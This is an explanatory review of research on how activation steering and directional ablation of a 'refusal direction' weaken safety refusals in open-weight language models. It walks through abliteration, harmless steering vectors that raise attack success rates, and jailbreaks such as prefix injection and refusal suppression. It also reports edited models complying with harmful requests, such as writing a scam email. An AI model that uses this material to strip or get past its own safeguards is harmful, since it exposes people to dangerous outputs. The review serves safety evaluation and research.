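# How better methods for editing a model's internal representations affect the removal of safeguards from open-weight models

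## What is representation editing, and when is an edit precise?

Representation editing changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes while processing text. A developer might use it to make answers shorter, more formal or easier for another program to read, without collecting thousands of examples and retraining the model. This matters for safety because refusal, a model's practice of declining requests for things like bomb-making instructions, depends on the same numbers. An edit aimed at style can disturb refusal by accident, and someone who has a copy of the model and wants it never to refuse can target refusal deliberately.

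### Open weights

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, then turns the model into a chat assistant. Some of those examples teach it to refuse harmful requests.

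An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama family. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline.

An open-weight release is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Companies that host their own models can also screen inputs and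 outputs with separate filters, but anyone running a downloaded copy can switch those filters off. The main safeguard included in the download is therefore the refusal behaviour stored in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safeguards in open-weight models are much easier to remove than those in closed ones.

The access that creates this problem also makes much of the research possible. A scientist who can only send prompts to a company's server cannot read or change the model's internal numbers.

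### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96). In each layer, an attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so the list for "it" can include what "it" refers to. A second part then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

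An activation is the list of numbers at any one point in this process. The model computes new activations for every prompt, using the same weights each time.

Layers do not overwrite the list they receive. Each one computes something from it and adds the result:

new h = h + (what the layer computed from h)

Here *h* is the activation, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains the stream as the sum of the original token's numbers and the outputs of all the layers so far. It is a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, which is why editing works. If a researcher adds something to the stream halfway through the model, every later layer receives it exactly as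 it would receive the output of an earlier layer.

One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of numbers rising and falling together. Many traits that people have names for seem to correspond to directions; *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among them. Researchers measure how far an activation lies along a direction with the dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results.

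### Adding a direction

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, written as labels and values inside braces and quotation marks. Software will usually reject the whole text if one bracket is missing. A developer who feeds a model's answers into another program therefore wants every answer to be valid JSON, but models do not always produce valid JSON even when prompted to.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, approached this by writing pairs of requests. One member of a pair might ask for some facts about the footballer Lionel Messi, and the other would ask for the same facts as valid JSON. They ran both through the model, recorded the activations at the end of each request, and subtracted. Over many pairs this amounts to a difference between two averages:

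v = mean(with trait) − mean(without trait)

Messi appears on both sides and so cancels out, leaving what the pairs have in common, which is the request for JSON. To check this, the researchers looked at which tokens the resulting vector made more likely. Opening brackets and the word "json" were near the top of the list.

The list *v* is a steering vector. To apply it, one adds it to the activations while the model writes its answer:

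h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Zero changes nothing, and a negative value pushes away from the trait. Too small a value has no visible effect, while too large a value can outweigh everything else in the stream and produce gibberish. For formats, Stolfo and colleagues adjusted the strength to the prompt. They rescaled the vector to length one to get *u*, then computed the average of u·h over requests that asked for the format. To each new activation they added just enough of *u* to reach that average. If requests for JSON average 9 along *u* and the new activation is at 2, the edit adds 7*u*. If the activation is already at 9, the edit adds nothing.

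Without a written instruction in the prompt, the four models tested met the format requirements about 10% of the time, by chance, and steering raised this to roughly 30%. With the instruction, the models already succeeded in 60% to 90% of cases, and steering gave a noticeable further gain in two of the four. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) later used the same method for JSON alone and raised valid output from 61% to 74% of test prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 69% to 81% on Gemma-7B-it. These are useful gains for a method that needs a few hundred examples and doesn't change the weights.

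The simplest way to find a vector is to take the difference between two averages. Some researchers train the vector directly, others let its strength vary from token to token, and a few train a second network that produces a vector from a written description of the trait. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 such methods with four baselines that use prompting or fine-tuning.

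### Removing a direction

Steering adds the same kind of push whether or not the trait is present. Directional ablation does something different: it finds out how much of a direction an activation contains and takes exactly that much away. For a direction *r* of length one,

h′ = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how much of the direction *r* is present in the activation *h*, and multiplying *r* by that amount gives the list to subtract from *h*. The resulting activation, h′, contains none of the direction, since r·h′ = r·h − (r·r)(r·h), and r·r is 1 because *r* has length one. In two dimensions, for example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), with the second number unchanged. The method is appealing because, in principle, it removes one direction without changing anything at right angles to it. Removing the JSON direction should therefore make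 the model worse at producing JSON, even on request, without affecting its knowledge of Messi.

An editor can make the same change by altering the weights that layers use to compute what they add to the residual stream, so that no layer adds anything along *r*. The outputs are the same, but editing the activations requires special code every time the model runs, whereas the edited weights are an ordinary model file that people can copy and run.

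Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set out this equivalence in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper that made the technique widely known. They studied 13 chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and reported that one direction largely controlled refusal in each. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it somewhat lowered scores on a test of truthfulness.

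The "refusal direction" is named for what it does. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that it might actually represent something like "harm" or "danger", and that their result might not hold for models they had not tested. They called the paper an existence proof, and researchers still dispute whether refusal depends on a single direction. The paper did establish that a safeguard developers had trained into very different models could depend on something an editor can isolate. Editing an open model's weights so that it stops refusing is commonly called abliteration.

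### What counts as a precise edit

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) separates two things people tend to mean by a "good" edit. Efficacy is how strongly the edit changes the trait it targets, and specificity is how far it leaves everything else unchanged. An edit that makes every answer valid JSON but also makes every answer wrong has high efficacy and low specificity, and is useless. The paper divides specificity further, because "everything else" includes both a model's arithmetic and its willingness to explain how to build a bomb.

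Their main example is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests that look harmful. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play because the request contains the word "knife". Before any editing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in their study complied with only 43% of a difficult test set of such requests. Suppose a developer steers a model to refuse less.

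The edit has efficacy if the model now answers the question about the prop knife.

An edit has general specificity if unrelated abilities survive, so that the model still writes fluent English and solves school mathematics problems. Some edits fail even this test. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that steering a model against an unwanted trait, such as flattery, after training could make it less capable overall.

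An edit has control specificity if it preserves behaviour close to the target. The developer wanted fewer mistaken refusals and presumably to keep the correct ones, so the test is whether the model still refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions.

An edit has robust specificity if that neighbouring behaviour also holds up when the prompts are disguised or adversarial. The usual disguise is a jailbreak, a piece of text written to get a request past a model's safeguards. Suppose the original model refuses the question about bombs with or without a jailbreak in front of it. If the edited model refuses only the plain question, the edit has control specificity but not robust specificity. Goyal and Daumé found this pattern repeatedly. Earlier evaluations could easily have missed it. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, most covered fluency or general test scores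 at best, two covered neighbouring behaviour, and none covered neighbouring behaviour under attack.

Goyal and Daumé also apply the scheme beyond refusal, to edits that make a model rely on a supplied document rather than its own memory. For these edits, the neighbouring behaviour is answering correctly from memory when no document is supplied, and the adversarial test is a document full of irrelevant distractions.

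However, it depends on someone deciding in advance which behaviours count as neighbours. The choice is obvious for over-refusal but not for JSON output. A developer who has confirmed that the brackets match and the answers make sense has no particular reason to also test whether the model still refuses questions about making bombs.

Researchers usually measure safety on harmful requests by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is easy, but a reply without an apology may be nonsense rather than dangerous advice, so most researchers have a second model judge whether the content is harmful. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Xiong and colleagues, for example, report one rate for the 400 harmful requests in a standard collection as written, and another for requests that an automated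 attacker keeps rewording in response to the model's replies. Comparing one paper's rate for unaltered requests with another paper's rate for reworded ones therefore reveals very little about the two models. A low rate alone also doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that refused everything would score zero.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of editing and safety often run together three claims that could be true or false independently.

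One claim is that harmless edits weaken safety as a side effect. A controlled experiment can test this by sending the same harmful requests to a model with and without the edit. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. In the set-up that Xiong and colleagues study, the developer steers the model, and the attacker can only type prompts and read the answers. The claim therefore applies to closed models as much as open ones, wherever a company steers the model it serves.

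Another claim is that people reuse better editing methods to remove safeguards from open-weight models. Experiments on side effects cannot settle this, because it is a claim about what people do. The evidence would have to show that people who remove refusal have adopted techniques developed for harmless edits, and that these techniques remove it better than their earlier ones did. Work on refusal can also influence methods for harmless edits, and Stolfo and colleagues cite it among the precedents for their JSON method. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) takes up both claims, treating steering as a tool for control and as a potential way to attack a model.

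The remaining claim, that publishing such methods increases harm, is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with a world in which the paper never appeared. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and the same reasoning applies to a method. Attackers could already undo refusal by fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards. Arditi and colleagues relied on the existence of this option when they defended publication. They accepted that their work made jailbreaking open models marginally easier, but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing weights. They may well be right, but this is a judgement, and they offered no measurement of how people went on to use the method.

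Better editing methods could even strengthen one of the first two claims while weakening the other. A more selective method, if it works as intended, should do less accidental damage to refusal when the target is JSON. When the target is refusal, the same method removes the safeguard and, because it is selective, leaves nearly everything else intact.

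## Do edits made for harmless purposes weaken refusal?

Edits made for harmless purposes often weaken refusal. In most of the published experiments, steering a chat model towards a harmless goal raised the share of harmful requests it answered, by between a few percentage points and more than thirty. The size of the increase depends on the model, the strength of the edit and how closely the goal is related to refusal. At least one vector built from harmless data caused no measurable harm.

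### Steering for compliance and for JSON

Xiong and colleagues tested two edits that a company might make to get a more useful assistant. They applied both to three open-weight chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. One edit was meant to stop the model from refusing ordinary requests, and the other was the JSON edit described in the previous section.

The compliance edit used 100 harmless instructions, such as a request to punctuate a sentence, each paired with two openings, one agreeing to help and one regretfully declining. Its steering vector is the main direction that separates the activations for the two kinds of opening. The JSON edit used 400 pairs of requests. Neither vector used any harmful requests.

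Both edits worked. On 100 new harmless requests, compliance steering cut refusals from 18% to 1% in Gemma, from 9% to 6% in Llama-2 and from 2% to zero in Llama-3. JSON steering raised valid output in Llama-3 from 63% to 69%, a smaller gain than in the other two models. Compliance steering also slightly raised all three models' scores for answer quality on harmless questions, in a comparison that used GPT-4 as the reference. A developer who saw only these results would have no reason to withhold the edit.

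The researchers then sent each model the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test collection, unmodified, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. Compliance steering raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, or from 8 harmful answers to 154, while reducing refusals of ordinary requests by two per hundred. (Another table in the paper gives 4% and 36% for the same comparison, so the exact figures are slightly uncertain.) JSON steering raised Llama-2's rate from zero to 11.5%, or 46 harmful answers.

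The compliance result is larger but less surprising. Xiong and colleagues compute a direction for refusal and then reverse its sign:

v_comply = −v_refusal

Adding this vector is the same as subtracting refusal, which Arditi and colleagues had already shown makes models comply with harmful requests. The examples behind the vector were all harmless, but a model uses much the same words to decline a punctuation exercise as to decline a question about bombs. There is little reason to expect that a direction found from harmless examples would leave refusal of harmful requests intact.

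The 38.5% is also hard to read as an accident, because the researchers chose the strength of the compliance edit partly to reduce refusals of harmful questions, which is the damage they then measured. They tried several strengths on Llama-3, measuring answer quality on harmless questions and the refusal rate on 100 harmful ones, and looked for a value that kept quality high and refusals low. They chose a strength at which quality matched the unedited model's, and used it for all three models. A developer who cared about safety would want refusals of harmful questions to stay high, and would probably see less damage.

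JSON steering has neither problem. Braces and quotation marks have nothing to do with harm, a formula sets the strength, and the researchers chose where in the model to apply the edit based on JSON validity alone. The 11.5% is therefore the better evidence that a harmless edit can weaken refusal. It also came from undisguised requests, so the edit lacks even what Goyal and Daumé call control specificity.

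The steered model was compared with an unedited model given the plain request, but not with an unedited model asked for JSON in the prompt. Asking for structured output might also weaken refusal, so a developer choosing between a prompt and a vector can't tell from this comparison which weakens it more.

Xiong and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection, SorryBench, this time counting refusals instead of harmful answers. A lower figure is worse:

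| Model | Harmful requests refused, unedited | With compliance steering | With JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 85% | 53% | 70% |

In Llama-2, JSON steering cost more refusals than compliance steering did, which is odd if closeness to refusal is what matters most.

The refusal rates in the Llama-3 row may be too low. The table's figures come from a small classifier that recognises refusals, and it counted the unedited model as refusing only a quarter of harmful requests. A second judge, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether an answer complies with the request, put that rate at 86%, falling to 30% with compliance steering. The two judges were only five points apart on the other two unedited models, so the small classifier may be missing the way Llama-3 phrases its refusals. Compliance steering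 lowered refusal in every model by both measures, but the drop in Llama-3 was 14 points according to the classifier and 56 according to the second judge. The classifier also produced the figures for refusals of harmless requests, so the 2% for unedited Llama-3 may be too low as well.

### When the attacker keeps trying

People can keep trying after a model refuses a harmful request, so Xiong and colleagues also tested the models against automated attacks that repeatedly reword the request.

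One of these attacks already succeeded on 77% of the HarmBench requests against unedited Llama-2. Compliance steering raised this to 95% and JSON steering to 88.75%. The number of requests on which the attack failed fell from 92 of 400 to 20 with compliance steering and 45 with JSON steering. For Llama-3, compliance steering raised the same attack's success rate from 73% to 93%.

The researchers also ran two weaker attacks on 50 requests to Llama-2. Without steering, these attacks succeeded 10% and 20% of the time. Compliance steering raised the rates to 20% and 34%, and JSON steering raised them to 14% and 26%. The JSON increases amount to two and three requests, too few to be evidence on their own, but they are in the same direction as the result of the larger test.

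Xiong and colleagues widen their claim in the version of the paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning to the list of harmless edits that erode refusal. Truthfulness would be an especially awkward addition, because a developer who steers for it is trying to make the model more trustworthy. But the abstract gives no separate figures for either trait. Its main figure, attack success above 80%, is unchanged from the February preprint, where rates that high appear for steered models under automated attack and not for steering alone. The abstract's wording has also softened slightly since the preprint, from steering that "systematically erodes" the safety margin to steering that "can erode" it.

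### Random directions and harmless features

If pushing a model's activations towards JSON weakens refusal, the cause could be something specific to JSON, or it could be that a push in any direction weakens refusal. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility by adding each of a thousand random directions to the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without steering, the models gave no harmful answers to any of the 100 test requests. With a random push, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8% of the time. The rate varied widely by subject. For Llama, it was 13% on requests about fraud and deception and 0.1% on requests that would cause economic harm.

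The team then tried meaningful directions, taken from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic or habit of speech, and a researcher can add a feature's direction to the activations like any other steering vector. Adding a "Portuguese" feature to Llama-3.1-8B made it reply in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it answer a harmful request that it had refused before.

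Of 1,000 features, 817 led the model to give a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests; 353 did so for at least five, and none did so for more than 35. The most damaging features had labels like "brand identity" and "providing a list of options", either of which a developer could plausibly want.

Over all 100 requests, steering along meaningful directions (features) produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average, the same as steering along random directions. On a single request about bomb-making, features gave harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often. The conference abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* calls the two comparable. Some of the damage from the JSON edit may therefore have little to do with JSON. Subtracting 4.6% from the 11.5% for JSON steering would not isolate the effect of JSON, since the models, requests and strengths all differ.

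The findings on individual requests mean that a small test can easily miss an unsafe vector. Most features broke refusal on at least one request, but a feature that broke it on one request usually failed to break it on another. If a vector leads to harmful answers on 5% of harmful requests, a developer who checks it against 20 of them chosen at random will see no harmful answer about a third of the time, and might reasonably conclude that the vector is safe.

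The first version of the paper, from September 2025, reported harmful compliance of 2% to 27% under random steering, and the ICLR 2026 version reported 1% to 13%. Weaker steering seems to explain most of the drop. In earlier tests on Llama and Qwen, Korznikov and colleagues added vectors one and a half to two times as long as the average activation. For the revision, they first measured how different steering strengths affected scores on a test of general knowledge, then used vectors half to three quarters as long as the average activation, which barely lowered the scores (Llama's accuracy fell by less than 1%). The lower range is fairer, because nobody would knowingly deploy a model whose general knowledge had collapsed.

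Even so, these are large edits. Adding a vector three quarters as long as the activation, at right angles to it, turns the activation by about 37 degrees. An edit that needs only a small vector might do much less damage.

One small test suggests that ordinary settings can be enough to weaken refusal. The researchers used a public service for steering Llama-3.1-8B and turned on the "brand identity" feature at the service's default strength. When asked for a scam email, the model said it would not write one and then wrote it. The paper gives a handful of such replies but no overall rate, so how often this happens is unknown. Counting refusal phrases is a poor way to measure safety because it would count replies like this one as refusals.

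For their main figures, Korznikov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether replies were harmful, and told it to treat nonsense as safe. People checked 100 replies that the judge had called harmful and agreed on 94, which rules out a large number of false alarms. This check doesn't measure how many harmful replies the judge missed, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

### A vector that did no harm

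In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues tested whether steering could produce the same effect without changing the weights of the model that answers. They fine-tuned six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, measured how the training shifted each model's activations on identical prompts, and added the average shift to the original model's activations.

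Edits made for harmless purposes could weaken refusal. Before steering, Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers on either of two collections of about 300 harmful requests. After steering, it gave such answers to 23% of the requests in one collection and 35% in the other. The fine-tuned model that the steering vector came from did so for 20% and 29%. Steering weakened refusal more than fine-tuning did in all six models.

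The vector comes from a model trained on bad examples, so none of this counts as a harmless edit. The "emergent misalignment" label is also slightly misleading here, because both collections consist of direct harmful requests, so the experiment mostly measures refusal. The control is more relevant to harmless edits. Cao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on Qwen3.5-27B with 6,000 examples of secure code, and the resulting vector produced no harmful answers on either collection. All but one of the 613 replies were coherent, so incoherence doesn't explain the lack of harmful answers.

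This counts against reading the random-direction results as proof that every edit weakens refusal. Cao and colleagues themselves conclude that steering is not inherently unsafe and that its safety depends heavily on how one builds the vector.

The control is only one vector on one model, though, and that vector may have had little effect. The researchers multiplied both vectors by the same number without first making them equally long, so if training on secure code had shifted the activations less, adding its vector also changed them less. They also measured harm and coherence, but not whether the secure-code vector improved the model's code. A vector that changes almost nothing would also pass a safety test, so the control needs a measure of efficacy too, like the JSON validity scores in Xiong and colleagues' experiment.

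In the same results, harmless fine-tuning on secure code weakened refusal. The model gave harmful answers to 10% of requests in one collection and 15% in the other. Oddly, the average shift that this training left in the activations did not weaken refusal.

Cao and colleagues also varied the strength of the insecure-code vector on Qwen3.5-27B. The share of replies that were both coherent and harmful was 0.3% at the weakest of five settings, rose to 37% at the middle one, then fell to 13% and finally to zero. Only 4 of 313 replies made sense at the strongest setting, so the zero doesn't show that safety recovered. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their Falcon models, where harmful answers peaked at 3% before the text became incoherent. A safety score from a single strength can therefore look good because the edit is too weak to have an effect or so strong that the model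 no longer works. But the weakest setting did almost no damage even with a vector taken from harmful training, which is mildly encouraging for developers who need only a weak edit.

### Other models and other settings

The three models in Xiong and colleagues' experiment are small and old by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters and release dates in 2023 and 2024. Later work makes it unlikely that the effect is limited to them. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* covers six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and finds that steering makes them less safe too. Korznikov and colleagues tested models as large as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When they set the steering strength to maximise harm, random directions drew harmful answers from it roughly a quarter of the time, so size alone evidently didn't protect it. But the largest open-weight models are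 much bigger, and whether an edit made for a harmless purpose would weaken their refusal as much is still an open question.

Most of these tests also consist of one request and one reply, but companies increasingly use models as agents that use software tools and work through tasks in many steps. In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) compared the same kind of steering in chat and agent settings. The loss of refusal was up to twice as large in the agent setting for some models and smaller for others. Passing a chat test is therefore weak evidence that a steered agent is safe, and developers have no simple way to correct the chat result for agent use.

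Edits can also affect aspects of safety other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark built on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, tracks unintended changes in other safety measures when researchers steer refusal, hallucination or bias. A developer who tests an edited model only on harmful requests could miss other damage.

Xiong and colleagues' prompt-only attackers are a threat to a company that steers a model on its own servers. Someone who downloads the original open weights gets the original refusal behaviour, because a steering vector is not part of the file unless a developer writes it into the weights. If a developer did that and shared the result, anyone who downloaded it would presumably get the weakened refusal too, although the steering experiments here all changed activations and not the steered model's weights.

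## Why does a harmless edit reach refusal?

A steering vector made for a harmless purpose can weaken refusal because it points partly away from the directions a model uses to refuse. This overlap is a good predictor of which vectors make a model less safe, but subtracting it from a vector removes only about a fifth of the effect. Some of the rest may arise because an edit that changes the first few words of an answer also changes what follows. Neither explanation fully accounts for why steering in random directions also weakens refusal.

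### Overlap with refusal

Imagine that a model refuses whenever a score based on its activation *h* passes a threshold. The simplest such score is a dot product, w·h, where *w* is a direction of length one that tracks how harmful a request looks. Steering replaces *h* with h + αv, which gives

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Xiong and colleagues give this as part of the explanation for their results. The edit moves the score of every request by the same amount, α(w·v). That amount depends on the length of the added vector and the angle between it and *w*. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

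Suppose the model refuses requests that score above 1. A plain request for bomb-making instructions scores 3, and a disguised version scores 1.4 because the disguise hides some of what makes the request look harmful. A developer then adds a vector of length 4 whose cosine with *w* is −0.2, which lowers both scores by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 2.2, but it answers the disguised one, which now scores 0.6.

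The same shift can also correct a wrong refusal. If the question about the prop knife scored 1.2, the model was wrongly refusing it, and at 0.4 the model answers it. A developer who tested just harmless requests and obviously harmful ones would see only improvement. Goyal and Daumé found this lack of robust specificity in real models.

If real models work like this, vectors that point further away from refusal should weaken it more, and reversing a vector should reverse its effect. Jailbreaks should make the effect larger, because they bring requests closer to the threshold. Removing a vector's overlap with the refusal direction should eliminate the damage.

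### An audit of six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested these predictions in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, an audit from March 2026. They used Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each model they built vectors for nine traits other than refusal, among them sycophancy, openness, survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. To build each vector, they ran a set of multiple-choice questions, once with the answer letter that expressed the trait and once with the letter that didn't, and averaged the differences in activations.

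They then steered the models towards and away from each trait and sent them 100 harmful requests in three forms. The first was the plain request. The second, a jailbreak known as prefix injection, added an instruction to begin the answer with a particular sentence. The third, known as refusal suppression, added an instruction not to apologise or use the usual words of refusal.

On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the jailbreaks, increases of more than 30 points were common, and changes ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. In one of the worst cases, steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised the rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak and to 80% with one. Steering mostly preserved general ability. Scores on a knowledge test changed by about 3 points or less in four of the models, but by as much as 8.5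 in Llama and 12.3 in Qwen 7B.

How a trait sounds was a poor guide to whether steering towards it made a model safer. Steering towards sycophancy generally produced more harmful answers, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems produced fewer, as did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights. The cosine similarity between each vector and the model's refusal direction was a better guide. Vectors that raised the attack success rate pointed partly away from the refusal direction, and vectors that lowered the rate pointed partly towards it. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

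Li and colleagues calculated how quickly the attack success rate rose as each vector's strength increased, and fitted a straight line to those slopes against the vectors' cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Under prefix injection, this similarity explained between 85% and 91% of the variance in the slopes in five of the six models, but 2% in Qwen 3B.

Overlap probably explained only 2% of the variance in Qwen 3B under prefix injection because there was very little variation to explain. Steering moved the model's attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, compared with 21 points in Qwen 14B. On plain requests, overlap explained 66% of the variance in Qwen 3B, and under refusal suppression it explained 88%. The other five models ranged from 61% to 92% on plain requests and from 64% to 98% under refusal suppression. Each line is fitted to only nine vectors, so the exact percentages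 are somewhat uncertain, but the direction of the relationship is consistent.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because the fitted line under prefix injection became steeper with model size. This conclusion is less secure. On plain requests, the four Qwen models had similar slopes, with no clear trend. The cosine also omits the vector's length, which affects the shift in the score just as much. If larger models have longer steering vectors, the line would be steeper without any change in sensitivity.

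Refusals of harmless requests also changed as expected. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, made these refusals rarer, while the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, made them much more common.

### Taking the overlap out

A correlation can't show that the overlap causes the damage, so Li and colleagues removed it. For a refusal direction *r* of length one, they replaced each steering vector with

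v′ = v − r(r·v)

This applies directional ablation to the steering vector instead of the model's activations, so the model's own refusal signal stays in place. It would reduce the shift to exactly zero in the toy example, but in the real models it typically reduced the average change in attack success by 15% to 25%. For Qwen 14B under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

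The overlap therefore causes some of the effect, but most of the effect remains without it. The cosine still explains 85% of the differences between vectors, possibly because a vector that points away from *r* also points away from other directions that contribute to refusal. Subtracting *r* would not remove the vector's overlap with those directions. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that later layers may recreate the part that the researchers removed.

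*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) gives some support to both ideas. The researchers built refusal vectors in three ways for one small Gemma model and one small Llama model. The cosines between vectors for the same model were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which of the model's connections carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A set found with one vector also worked for the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. Vectors that point in quite different directions can evidently still work through the same parts of a model.

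Cheng and colleagues also checked which words one of the Gemma vectors made more likely, and the words had no recognisable connection with refusal. After the attention parts of later layers had transformed the vector, the words included "prohibition" and "never". Later layers can thus produce a refusal signal from a vector that doesn't appear to contain one. But all of these vectors were built to change refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that a vector for JSON or openness would use the same connections.

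### The first few words

Each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, so an answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but" usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" rarely does. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment. Just making refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training made it about as safe as a model with it.

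Xiong and colleagues apply the idea to steering by splitting the probability of an answer into two factors:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

An edit can make harmful answers more common just by changing how responses open. In an invented example, a model opens with a refusal on 97% of harmful requests. It gives a harmful answer after 1% of those openings and 60% of all others, so about 3% of its answers are harmful overall (0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.6). If steering reduces refusal openings to 80%, harmful answers rise to about 13%, even though the rate after each kind of opening hasn't changed.

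This account fits the JSON edit particularly well. JSON normally starts with a bracket and a refusal normally doesn't, so an edit that makes a bracket more likely as the first token makes a refusal less likely. This would be true even if the JSON vector were at right angles to the refusal direction.

To look for the effect, Xiong and colleagues collected 125 harmful answers written by another model and ran them through Llama-3 and Gemma with and without steering. At each token they compared the steered and unsteered predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as the difference between them increases. The difference was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off. Both the compliance edit and the JSON edit produced this pattern.

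The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. KL divergence measures how much the predictions change, but not what they change to. A JSON edit should change the first token of any answer, harmful or not, so an early peak partly reflects the edit working as intended. The higher peak for harmful requests is more informative. A stricter test would steer only the first few tokens and check whether the model still gives harmful answers.

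The scam email that Korznikov and colleagues obtained is a counterexample, since the model wrote it after an opening that declined to.

How far the account applies also depends on how developers train their models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) presents a training method for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. On harmful requests, the trained model continued to differ strongly from the original well beyond the start of the output. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal. A reasoning model's first words are part of its reasoning, so changing them may affect the answer less.

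### Reading a boundary off a plot

Xiong and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and they also looked for a shift in the activations. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier that compares a dot product with a threshold, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe was highly accurate across the layers of Llama-3. This makes a score like w·h plausible, but it doesn't show that the model uses that score to decide whether to refuse.

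They then plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. A straight line on the plot separated most harmful requests from harmless ones. With compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests were on the harmless side of the line, compared with 58.2% for JSON steering.

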